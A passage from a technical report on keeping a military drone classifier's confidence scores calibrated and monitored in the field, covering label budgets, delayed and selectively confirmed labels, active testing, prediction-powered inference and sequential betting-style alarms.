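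The number of labels grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$ because a model might use about $1/\varepsilon$ different scores, and each score needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels for the observed share of right answers to fall within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. For a target of 0.1, that means ten scores with 100 labels each, or about 1,000 labels in total.

| Target calibration error | Labels, if the constant is 1 | Time at 10 labels a day |
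|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 days |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 2.2 years |
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 34 years |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 274 years |

Hu and colleagues do not specify the constant. The settings in their proof imply that it is about 230 for squared error with a target of 0.1, so a strict guarantee would take about 230,000 labels instead of 1,000.

Their experiment needed far fewer cases. They showed a network 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs 100 times over, and in the second half they flipped each label with 20% probability. This changed the right answers without changing the images, as decoys would. Over all 200,000 cases, the network's own scores had a calibration error of 0.154. Calibeating alone reduced it to 0.058, and recalibration reduced it to 0.012. A constant of 1 would give a predicted error of 0.017, so the table may be a reasonable rough guide when there is no opponent.

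Recalibration lowered accuracy to 78.6% over the stream. When Hu and colleagues applied calibeating before recalibrating, accuracy was 82.4% and the calibration error was still only 0.013.

A drone unit should therefore expect to need about 1,000 labels to get within 10 points and 8,000 to get within 5. It could use fewer labels if it displayed fewer distinct scores. For example, three levels with 100 labels each would require only 300. The larger numbers are needed to protect against arbitrary changes. If conditions are stable and the scores are wrong in a simple way, ordinary Platt scaling may need only a few dozen labels.

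At its 2025 rate, Ukraine's ePoints scheme could supply 125,000 labels in about eight weeks. But the labels would help with recalibration only if one model had made all the predictions and the records were not biased towards successes.

### What delay adds to the cost

When labels are delayed, the software has to score new vehicles before the labels for earlier ones arrive. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses a standard solution, which is to run several copies of an online method. Each copy scores one vehicle and waits for its label before scoring another, so the method's original guarantee applies to each copy. If all the copies are waiting when a vehicle appears, the software starts another copy.

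The drawback is that each copy learns from only a small share of the labels. If the drone makes 10 calls a day and every label takes 14 days, 140 labels are outstanding at any time, and the software needs 141 copies. If the original method has a regret of at most $f(n)$ after $n$ cases, and $G$ is the largest number of outstanding labels, the copies together have a regret of at most

$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right).$$

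For a method whose regret grows with $\sqrt{n}$, this is about 12 times the regret without delay, and the unit would need 141 times as many calls to reach the same average regret. Under the same formula, the limit on regret for online Platt scaling after 10,000 calls rises from 0.044 to about 3 per call. That limit is too high to be useful, since always displaying 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.69 per call.

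Delay multiplies regret only in the worst case, where the enemy changes tactics each time the labels from the previous tactics arrive. If the calls are random draws from fixed conditions, delay adds to the regret. The added amount depends on the number of outstanding labels, so its effect on the average regret per call shrinks as calls accumulate.

Joulani and colleagues' main theorem assumes that delays do not depend on the method's predictions. A commander who sends patrols to the highest-scored targets first would violate this assumption. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) allows the delay to differ from case to case and splits the regret into a learning term, which would exist without delay, and a drift term, which delay causes.

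The drone's scores should also be calibrated separately for different conditions, such as cloudy weather or long range. Multicalibration requires this for many overlapping groups at once. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to achieve it with delayed labels. In its example, a doctor predicts whether patients have a disease but finds out only at a follow-up visit. The doctor must see other patients in the meantime, and nobody knows when each patient will return.

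They represent each group by a test function $h$, and require the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(x_t,p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)$$

to grow more slowly than the number of cases $T$. If $h$ is 1 in cloudy weather and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of armed vehicles seen in cloudy weather minus the number that the scores predicted. For tests that combine a fixed set of features, the error is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T+\sum_t d_t}$, where $d_t$ is the delay of label $t$, measured in cases.

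With a constant of 1, the average error after 1,000 calls would be about 0.04 if the labels came at once and 0.38 if each came 140 calls late. With that delay, reducing the error to 0.04 would take about 70,000 calls. The result holds even if delays depend on the outcome, because every label eventually counts, but it too is a guarantee about long-run averages.

### How long does a drop in accuracy stay hidden?

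Suppose 90% of the drone's calls are right until day 0, when the enemy introduces decoys and accuracy falls to 70%. Labels take 14 days to arrive, and the engineers display the average of the last 30 days of labels. On day $t$, those labels describe calls made between day $t-44$ and day $t-14$, so the displayed score is

$$\hat{A}(t) = 0.90 - 0.20 \times \frac{t-14}{30} \quad \text{for } 14 \le t \le 44.$$

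The score stays at 0.90 until day 14, falls to 0.80 by day 29, and reaches the correct value of 0.70 on day 44. At 10 calls a day, operators would see 440 calls in that time, with about 58 more mistakes than the scores implied.

A shorter window responds faster but makes the estimate noisier.

| Window | Labels in the window | Standard error at 70% | Halfway down | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
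| 7 days | 70 | 5.5 points | Day 17.5 | Day 21 |
| 30 days | 300 | 2.6 points | Day 29 | Day 44 |
| 90 days | 900 | 1.5 points | Day 59 | Day 104 |

No window can reveal the drop before day 14, because no labels from the new conditions exist until then.

If accuracy instead falls steadily by 0.2 points a day, the estimate is out of date by 14 days plus half the window. A 30-day window then gives a score that is 5.8 points too high, and a 7-day window gives one 3.5 points too high. With sampling error included, the typical error is about 6.4 points for 30 days and 6.5 for 7 days. The best window is about 15 days, with an error of 5.7 points. If labels arrived at once, the best window would be about 22 days. The delay makes the best window shorter because each extra day of age adds more to the total error when the estimate is already old.

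Keeping every label can be much worse after a sudden change. Gupta and Ramdas describe a simple method that refits Platt scaling on all the data about every 100 cases. They call the interval between refits a window, but it does not limit how far back the data go. If a unit simply averaged all its labels and had 1,000 from before the decoys, 90% of them right, it would need 3,000 new ones to bring the average down to 75%. At 10 labels a day, that would take 300 days from the first new label.

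If engineers know when the conditions changed, perhaps because a patrol captured a decoy, they can do better by discarding all labels for earlier calls. On day 17, they would have only 30 labels from the new conditions, with a standard error of 8.4 points, but the average would no longer be biased. The 30-day window would still give a score of 0.88.

### When mistakes take longer to confirm

Right and wrong calls can take different amounts of time to confirm. Exploding ammunition might quickly show that a vehicle was armed, while someone might have to inspect the wreck to find out that it was a civilian truck. Suppose it takes 3 days on average to confirm a right call and 20 to discover a wrong one, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution, so a label that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each day.

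Of 100 calls, 70 are right. After 5 days, the unit has labels for an average of $70(1-e^{-5/3})$ = 56.8 right calls and $30(1-e^{-5/20})$ = 6.6 wrong ones. Accuracy among the labelled calls is therefore about 90%, although the true figure is 70%.

| Days since the calls | Right calls with labels | Wrong calls with labels | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 5 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 90% |
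| 14 | 69.3 | 15.1 | 82% |
| 30 | 70.0 | 23.3 | 75% |
| 60 | 70.0 | 28.5 | 71% |

Waiting removes almost all of this bias, but it makes the scores older. If engineers used only calls at least 60 days old and averaged them over 30 days, a sudden drop in accuracy would take 90 days to show up fully.

Online advertisers have a similar problem, because a customer may buy something days after clicking an advertisement. If they count every click without a purchase as a failure, they underestimate how well recent advertisements work. After 5 days, counting the drone's unconfirmed calls as wrong would give an accuracy of 57%, while ignoring them would give 90%.

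Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) estimates the outcome and the delay together. In the drone's terms, let $p$ be the chance that a call is right and $1/\lambda$ the average number of days it takes to confirm a right call. If a call has no confirmation after $e$ days, it is either wrong or right but still awaiting confirmation. The probability of this is

$$1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda e}.$$

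A confirmation after $d$ days has a probability density of $p\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$. Engineers choose the $p$ and $\lambda$ that make the records most probable. Both parameters can depend on features such as the weather. In the example, 43 of the 100 calls have no confirmation after 5 days, and by the model's estimate, 13 of these will turn out right. Adding them to the 57 confirmed calls gives the correct total of 70.

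Researchers have since developed many alternatives. *TWICE* (2026), a method for predicting purchases over long periods, cites Chapelle's paper and about a dozen others on delayed feedback. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026), a benchmark, cites several that change parts of Chapelle's approach. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) avoid assuming a particular shape for the delays, and Yasui and colleagues (2020) treat the difference between early and final labels as a kind of distribution shift. Later methods sample cases by how much time has passed or correct the provisional labels.

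Weighting can also correct the drone's records. After 5 days, 81% of right calls and 22% of wrong ones have labels. Dividing the 56.8 and 6.6 labels by these rates gives 70 right calls and 30 wrong ones. Engineers would have to estimate the rates from older calls, and the result is sensitive to errors in those estimates. If wrong calls took 20 days to discover but engineers assumed 10, they would estimate an accuracy of 81%. If they assumed 30 days, they would estimate 62%. The delays could easily change if the front moved or patrols became less frequent.

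Another option is to group labels by the day they arrive instead of the day of the call. If a model makes 10 calls a day at a steady 70% accuracy, an average of 7 "right" labels and 3 "wrong" ones arrive each day, however long they took. The share of "right" labels therefore matches the accuracy, without any need to model the delays. But if accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, the share stays too high for weeks, because the number of "right" labels falls within days while the number of "wrong" ones builds up more slowly. The share would still be 84% on day 5 after the drop and 76% on day 20.

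All of these corrections assume that the missing labels are only late. If some never arrive, engineers also have to correct for selective labels.

### Can old labels make the scores worse?

Suppose the enemy uses decoys every other fortnight, so accuracy alternates between 90% and 70%. If labels take 14 days and the engineers use a very short window, the software always displays the previous fortnight's accuracy, which is wrong by 20 points. A score left at 0.90 would be wrong by 20 points only half the time. A 28-day window would settle at 0.80, which is always wrong by 10 points. Changes this fast are plausible, since Haun recalls that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days in Kosovo.

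Forecasting experiments have found that updating a model can do harm when feedback is late. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, tested models on data that differed from their training data. One model was trained on data from an electricity transformer and made forecasts for another in a different region. A second was trained on flu records for 2009 to 2020 and forecast those from 2021 onwards, and a third was trained on Miami weather and forecast New York weather. The researchers kept each main network fixed and updated a small correction layer as outcomes arrived.

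They then delayed the outcomes by different amounts relative to how far ahead the model was forecasting, which was 96 time steps for the transformer and the weather and 48 for flu. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is comparable only within a column.

| Delay before outcomes arrive | Transformer | Flu | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Half the forecast length | 0.89 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
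| The forecast length | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
| Twice the forecast length | 1.86 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| Original model, no updates | 2.56 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

The error rose with every increase in delay. For flu and weather, long delays made updating worse than leaving the original model alone. The original transformer model was so inaccurate that even very old outcomes improved it. The delay at which updating became harmful also depended on the error measure. By mean squared error, updating still helped when the delay was half the forecast length for flu and the full forecast length for weather.

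Updating the network's last layer as well made the forecasts worse. Even with a delay of one step, the error rose from 0.56 to 0.71 for the transformer, from 0.93 to 1.48 for flu and from 0.43 to 0.74 for weather. Huang and colleagues suggest that extra flexibility can hurt when feedback is delayed. This is a reason to prefer a method with few adjustable numbers, such as Platt scaling, when a classifier's labels are old and scarce.

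The general pattern should carry over to classification, since old labels describe old conditions there too, but the delay at which updating becomes harmful may be very different. Huang and colleagues measured the size of forecasting errors in this test, not calibration. Each outcome arrived on a fixed schedule whatever its value, so there was no bias from bad outcomes being confirmed later than good ones. A classifier may also need more labels to detect a change, because a label shows only whether a prediction was right, while a forecast's outcome shows how far off the forecast was. Finally, the test used weather and flu forecasts, where no one was trying to defeat the model.

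A unit with an archive of labelled calls could look for its own limit on label delay by replaying the calls in order, withholding each label for 7, 14 or 30 days, and comparing the updated scores with the original ones. The archive would need to include periods when the enemy changed tactics, because in stable conditions even very old labels would appear harmless.

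## How should a small number of checks be spent?

A unit that orders its own checks can avoid much of the bias in reports that arrive by chance, because it chooses which calls to check. If it can make only a few checks, it has to decide how precise the score needs to be, which calls to check and how to combine the results with evidence that is easier to get.

### How many random checks does a score need?

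If a unit checks $n$ random calls and a share $p$ of all calls are right, the observed share will be within a margin $d$ of $p$ about 95% of the time when

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Estimating an accuracy near 90% with a margin of error of 5 points takes 139 checks, and a margin of 2 points takes 865. If the accuracy is 70%, the 5-point margin takes 323.

These numbers are for one score. Checking ten score bands separately would take about 1,390 checks, and more if predictions in the lower bands are right less often. At ten checks a day, that is over four months of work. A unit can reduce the number by checking only the bands that affect a decision. If operators never act on a score below 0.85, it matters little whether a score of 0.6 should be 0.7.

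Noticing a large drop in accuracy also takes far fewer checks than measuring it. If 90% of a model's predictions are right, 20 random checks will find five or more mistakes only about 4% of the time, compared with about 76% of the time if accuracy has fallen to 70%.

### Fitting one number instead of ten

Suppose a unit spreads 100 checks evenly over ten bands between 0.5 and 1. If engineers treat each band separately, the estimate at a score of 0.9 uses only ten labels and has a standard error of 9.5 points. If they assume that every logit is too high by the same amount, they can use all 100 labels to estimate that amount, and the standard error at 0.9 falls to about 2.2 points. This is why temperature scaling and Platt scaling needed so many fewer labels than isotonic regression in the experiments described earlier.

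The assumption can be wrong. In the drone's first field test, calls with scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 were right 65%, 70% and 70% of the time. Shifting all the logits by the same amount to match the overall accuracy gives scores of 0.45, 0.62 and 0.83. The top score is still 13 points too high, and the bottom one is now 20 points too low. More checks would make the fitted shift more precise but wouldn't correct these errors, so before displaying the fitted scores, engineers should compare them with the results in two or three broad bands.

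Reference data can also stand in for some of the missing labels. Engineers treat the reference accuracy as if it came from $k$ earlier checks, 90% of them right. If $r$ of $n$ new checks are right, the score becomes

$$\frac{0.9\,k + r}{k + n}.$$

With $k$ = 20 and six right calls out of ten, the score is 0.80. The ten checks alone would give 0.60, with a standard error of 15 points. The value of $k$ should depend on how much accuracy has varied between past deployments, not on the number of reference images. If accuracy in those deployments typically differed from the test figure by 6.5 points, $k$ should be about 20. Counting 1,000 reference calls in full would give a score of 0.897, and the new checks would barely affect it.

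This kind of prior is only as good as the past deployments it is based on. Suppose perfect decoys cut the correct score to 0.45, and no earlier enemy used any. A prior with the weight of 20 checks would keep the score above 0.50 until the unit had made about 160 new checks.

### Choosing the calls that are most likely to be wrong

Random checks spend most of the budget confirming right answers. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, propose choosing cases where the model is probably wrong, then weighting the results to remove the bias this creates. Let $N$ be the number of calls and $M$ the number of checks. At step $m$, the software picks call $i_m$ with probability $q(i_m)$ from those it has not yet picked. The loss $L$ is 1 if the call is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate is

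$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + (u_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $u_m$ is the call's chance of selection in a purely random draw, divided by its actual chance $q(i_m)$. When $N$ is much larger than $M$, the weight $v_m$ is close to $u_m$, so a call with twice the average chance of being checked counts about half as much as one with the average chance.

For example, the drone makes 10,000 "armed" calls. In 2,000 of them the vehicle is half hidden, and 40% of those calls are wrong. The other 8,000 are clear, and 4% are wrong, so the true error rate is 11.2%. If the software is four times as likely to pick a given half-hidden call for checking as a given clear one, 100 checks will include about 50 of each kind, with about 20 mistakes among the half-hidden calls and 2 among the clear ones. The raw error rate in the sample is 22%, almost twice the true rate.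 Weighting each half-hidden call by about 0.4 and each clear one by about 1.6 gives a corrected estimate of (20 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.6)/100, or 11.2%.

The standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for 100 random checks. A unit would need about 140 random checks to match it. Favouring the doubtful calls more strongly would not help. Half-hidden calls are ten times as likely to be wrong as clear ones, but giving them ten times the chance of a check would make the estimate no more precise than with random checks, because each rare mistake on a clear call would carry a weight of 2.8. When the outcome is either right or wrong, the estimate is most precise if each call's chance of a check is proportional to the square root of its chance of being wrong, which here favours half-hidden calls over clear ones by about three to one.

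Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random checking to reach the same precision on two easier image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. They report median errors, which hide the occasional very bad estimate.

The reduction in checks depends on a good guide to where the mistakes are, and the model's own confidence may be a poor one. Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 pictures of clothing and found that choosing checks by the network's own uncertainty did worse than choosing at random. The best guide was a random forest, a much simpler model, because it made different mistakes and so could flag answers that the network got wrong with high confidence. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, later found that random checks beat this form of active testing on both CIFAR-100 and a larger image dataset,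 probably because the guide model predicted the losses badly.

Dividing the cases into groups first gives some protection against a bad guide to which ones to check. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) split the cases by features such as brightness or predicted class. They give each group its proportional share of the checks and favour doubtful cases only within a group. The table shows how many random checks one chosen check was worth.

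| Data | Model's error rate | Checks | Favouring doubtful cases | The same, within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (small set) | 3.8% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

On a larger set of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong only 1% of the time, one check within groups was as useful as 8.97 random ones. A fielded classifier that is wrong 10 to 30% of the time is more like the credit model, so a unit should expect to need modestly fewer checks.

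### Using machine labels for every call

A unit could have another model review the footage of every call and judge whether the drone's answer was right. These machine labels cost little, but they contain mistakes. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced under that name, a few true labels correct the average of the machine labels. If $f_i$ is the machine label for call $i$ and $y_i$ the true one, both 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the estimate is

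$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} (f_i - y_i).$$

Suppose the reviewing model passes 80% of 10,000 calls. The unit checks 100 random calls from the 10,000 and finds 70 right, but the model passed 78 of the same 100. The model's pass rate on the sample is therefore 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is that 72% of all the calls are right.

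The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the difference between the two kinds of label and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of the machine labels. If the model passed 10 wrong calls and failed 2 right ones, $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is 0.114, while the variance of the true labels is 0.21. The margin is 6.7 points instead of 9.0, so the 100 checks are worth about 180.

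If the machine labels are bad enough, they save no checks. With 22 disagreements instead of 12 and the same gap of 8 points, the margin would be slightly wider than with the checks alone. If perfect decoys led the reviewing model to pass every call, the formula would give 100% − 30% = 70%, the same result as the checks alone, so the machine labels would save nothing but would not make the estimate wrong.

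*PPI++* (2023) reduces the risk of losing precision by multiplying the machine labels by a weight $\lambda$, which is 0 if the labels are useless and 1 in the original method. With the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between machine and true labels. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.71, so the variance falls by about half.

But engineers have to estimate the best weight from the same few checks. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can add more error than the weighting removes. For normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ for the weighting to help, which is 0.24 for 20 checks and 0.10 for 100. Right-or-wrong labels are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide for the drone. The paper also shows that using the same checks to choose the weight and to calculate the margin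 can make the margin too narrow. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the checks and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

The same correction works for recalibration, because Platt scaling is a logistic regression and prediction-powered inference covers logistic regression. Let $\ell_i(y)$ be the same −log $q$ penalty as in temperature scaling, calculated as if $y$ were the correct label for call $i$. If $f_i$ and $y_i$ now stand for the machine and true class of the vehicle, engineers choose $a$ and $b$ to minimise

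$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(f_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \bigl[\ell_i(y_i) - \ell_i(f_i)\bigr].$$

Without the second term, they would be calibrating the drone to agree with the reviewing model, mistakes included.

### Checking where the machine labels are least reliable

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine machine labels with a deliberate choice of checks. Each call gets a check with its own probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the check happens and 0 if not. The estimate and its variance are

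$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_i + (y_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right], \qquad \frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

If the machine label for a call is certain to be right, that call adds nothing to the last term and needs no check. The best $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the machine label's error.

Suppose the reviewing model is wrong about 4% of 800 clear calls and 36% of 200 obscured ones. The square roots of these rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so an obscured call should be three times as likely to be checked as a clear one. With a budget of 100 checks, the unit would check about 43 obscured calls and 57 clear ones. If it spread its checks evenly, it would need about 133 to reach the same precision.

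Zrnic and Candès found a similar saving of about 25% when they estimated approval of two US politicians from survey answers. Compared with using no machine labels, the saving was over 85% for one politician and over 70% for the other. But when they trained the predicting model on only ten people, choosing by the model's uncertainty was worse than choosing at random. Retraining the model after every 100 answers fixed this. A unit facing a new enemy vehicle would start with a similarly poor reviewing model.

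Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine machine labels with active testing. They subtract the loss that the machine label predicts from the true loss, then check the cases where the difference is likely to be large. On CIFAR-100, this beat both random checks and ordinary active testing.

### How much do these methods save in monitoring?

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested prediction-powered inference on a stream of photographs with steadily increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The model's average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor that combined true and machine labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels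 never raised an alarm.

They also monitored the Brier score, which depends partly on calibration, using the model's own answers as machine labels. The alarm then came at about step 760 instead of 790. In a test on a question-answering language model, where the harm began at step 280, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. It came earlier with a stronger reviewing model, at step 450 on average for the strongest and 509 for the weakest.

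These savings are small. At ten true labels a day, needing 40 fewer labels would trigger the photograph alarm four days sooner, but still 16 days after the error passed the limit. Part of that delay comes from averaging over the whole stream, which dilutes recent mistakes with old successes.

Other recent work tries to make better use of the machine labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that recalibrating the machine predictions on the checked cases can make the final estimate more precise without any retraining. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), Brawand, Peterson and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, divide one budget between cheap reviewers, expensive reviewers and true labels. They choose which reviewers to consult for each case, and the method's advantage varied with the costs and the kinds of error.

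### True labels from outside combat

Some true labels do not require anyone to approach an enemy vehicle. None of these sources covers every kind of shift.

| Source | How the unit knows the answer | What it fails to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented range | Staff place each vehicle and record its position | The enemy's class mix, local terrain and weather, and decoys that the range does not own |
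| Exercise | Participants log their movements | The enemy's class mix, vehicles and deception |
| Friendly vehicles near the front | They report their own positions | How enemy vehicles look, how common they are, and enemy decoys |
| Planted test cases | Engineers insert images or set out vehicles themselves | Any change that the engineers did not think of |
| Later ground access | Inspectors examine the vehicle or wreck | Changes since the call, and vehicles that someone has removed |

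Friendly vehicles help with covariate shift because the drone films them with the same camera and through the same haze as enemy vehicles. Of these sources, only ground access can reveal an unfamiliar enemy decoy, but the enemy may have changed its methods by the time access is possible.

Range results can mislead if engineers use the accuracy measured there as the score. Suppose that in a range test in haze, the drone labels 85% of armed vehicles and 14% of other vehicles "armed". If half the vehicles on the range are armed, 86% of these labels are right, but that figure depends on the mix the range staff chose. If the drone labels 26% of vehicles in the field "armed", the label-shift calculation gives an armed share of (0.26 − 0.14)/(0.85 − 0.14), or 17%, and a score of 0.55. A range is therefore better for measuring how the model responds to each class than how often its labels are right.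 Even the lower score depends on enemy vehicles looking like the ones on the range.

Repeated pictures of the same vehicle also provide fewer independent checks than their number suggests. If the drone photographs each of a range's five vehicles 40 times, and results for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the 200 images are worth only about ten independent checks.

Planted cases can also measure how often human analysts and reviewing models make mistakes. Brawand and colleagues paired AI-written summaries of laboratory results with altered copies of the patients' records and asked language models to spot the mismatch. The researchers changed 15% of the entries for hard cases and 50% for easy ones. They point out that these labels show only whether someone altered the record, and that no clinician confirmed them. Similarly, a reviewer who catches every inflatable tank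 that the engineers set out may still miss decoys built by the enemy.

### Is a random check worth the surveillance time?

If each check takes 20 minutes of flight, 139 checks take 46 hours that the same aircraft could have spent finding targets or assessing damage. A commander may reasonably object to using that time to check randomly chosen calls, many of them plainly right. Targeted checks seem the obvious compromise. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests labelling the cases where a model is most uncertain, because it often performs badly on them.

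A good decoy, however, produces a confident answer. If 5% of the drone's "armed" calls are decoys with scores of 0.99, and the reviewing model passes them too, a rule that checks only doubtful calls may never select one. With 59 random checks of "armed" calls, the unit has a 95% chance of finding at least one decoy. With ten, the chance is only 40%, so if a very small share of checks is random, those checks have to accumulate over weeks before they offer much protection.

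Choosing some checks at random also makes the targeted checks usable for calibration. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, warn that labels gathered to improve a model are unsuitable for calibrating it because they weren't selected at random. Weighting can correct for this if the chances of selection are known, but a mistake on a call that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being checked would count as 1,000 mistakes. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the targeted rule with a uniform one, giving the two equal weight by default when checks arrive one at a time. If the budget covers 10% of calls, every call then has at least a 5% chance of being checked, and no result counts for more than 20 calls.

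The protection also depends on carrying out the checks that the draw selects. If a crew cannot reach a vehicle and inspects an easier one instead, the sample is no longer random. The unit should record the failed check as an unknown outcome. If 28 of 139 checks fail in this way, the model's accuracy on the sample could lie anywhere within a 20-point range, even before sampling error. A smaller sample that crews can complete may therefore be more useful than a larger one that they cannot.

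## When should operators be warned, and who may change the scores?

If a unit checks a few calls and reviews the results every day, chance will eventually make a good score look wrong. Operators will learn to ignore the warnings if the unit issues one every time this happens, but they will go on trusting a failed score if the unit waits for overwhelming evidence. Statistical methods can limit false alarms however often the unit reviews the results, but an alarm does not show what went wrong or who should correct it.

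### Why repeated tests give false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the unit runs it once, on a number of checks fixed in advance. If the unit runs it every week on that week's checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the unit instead tests all the data collected so far each week, that chance grows more slowly but still approaches 100% if the testing goes on long enough.

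In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated outcomes with a true average of 0.6 and calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time. It met this standard when they calculated it once, at a fixed sample size. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

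One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. This prevents excess false alarms but does not account for successive tests sharing most of their data. In the same simulations, the resulting limits were looser than those of a method designed for continuous monitoring.

### An alarm that works like a bet

Suppose a unit will accept up to 15% mistakes among "armed" calls scored 0.9, and checks such calls at random. It can monitor them by imagining a gambler who bets that the error rate is higher:

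1. The gambler starts with a total of 1.
2. If a check shows that a call was wrong, the software multiplies the total by 2. If the call was right, it multiplies the total by 0.82 (exactly 14/17).
3. The software warns operators when the total reaches 20.

If 15% of the calls are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 14/17 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If fewer are wrong, the gambler tends to lose. Statisticians call such a total a test martingale, or a supermartingale if it can shrink on average. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives Ville's inequality as the basis for this kind of monitoring. Under this inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With a threshold of 20, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the unit looks at the total after every check for years.

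If decoys raise the error rate to 30%, a typical 40 checks include 12 mistakes and bring the total to 18, and a typical 50 include 15 and bring it to 37. For an error rate $r$ and a limit $\tau$, the number of checks needed is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{r\ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}},$$

which is 42 here. The multipliers 2 and 0.82 are the best ones for detecting an error rate of 30%. At 20% the gambler would lose on average, so engineers usually split the stake among several bets.

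A long good period can also delay a later warning. After 100 checks with 10 mistakes, the total is below 0.00003, and recovering would take almost 150 extra checks at the new error rate. The software can avoid this delay by resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls lower, but this changes the guarantee. With a threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1,000 checks, or 100 days at ten checks a day.

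| Error rate after the change | Checks before an alarm | Time at ten checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 764 | 76 days |
| 30% | 96 | 10 days |
| 50% | 21 | 2 days |

These figures assume the best bet for each error rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that delays are generally shorter for more harmful shifts. If labels take 14 days to arrive, the alarm for a 30% error rate comes about 24 days after the decoys arrive.

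### Comparing the field with the test

The unit chose the 15% limit described above. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure instead derives its limit from the reference data. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of confidence limits that are all valid together with high probability.

1. Engineers choose a measure of error, such as the share of wrong answers or the Brier score, and the largest increase they will tolerate.
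2. They calculate an upper limit on the error in the reference data. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 cases gave a margin of about 2.5 points.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, the software calculates a lower limit on the average error in the field since monitoring began.
4. It gives a warning if the field's lower limit exceeds the reference data's upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

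If each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images distorted in several ways. Only one distortion, moving the digits within the image, consistently did serious harm, although it looks the mildest to a person.

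Step 3 averages all the labels since monitoring began, so old successes can delay a warning, as in the earlier example of a unit that kept every label.

The guarantees also cover only the kind of calls that get checked. In the earlier example of selective confirmation, 93% of the confirmed calls were right but only 70% of all calls were, so an alarm set at 15% mistakes among confirmed calls would not go off.

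### Monitoring with few labels or none

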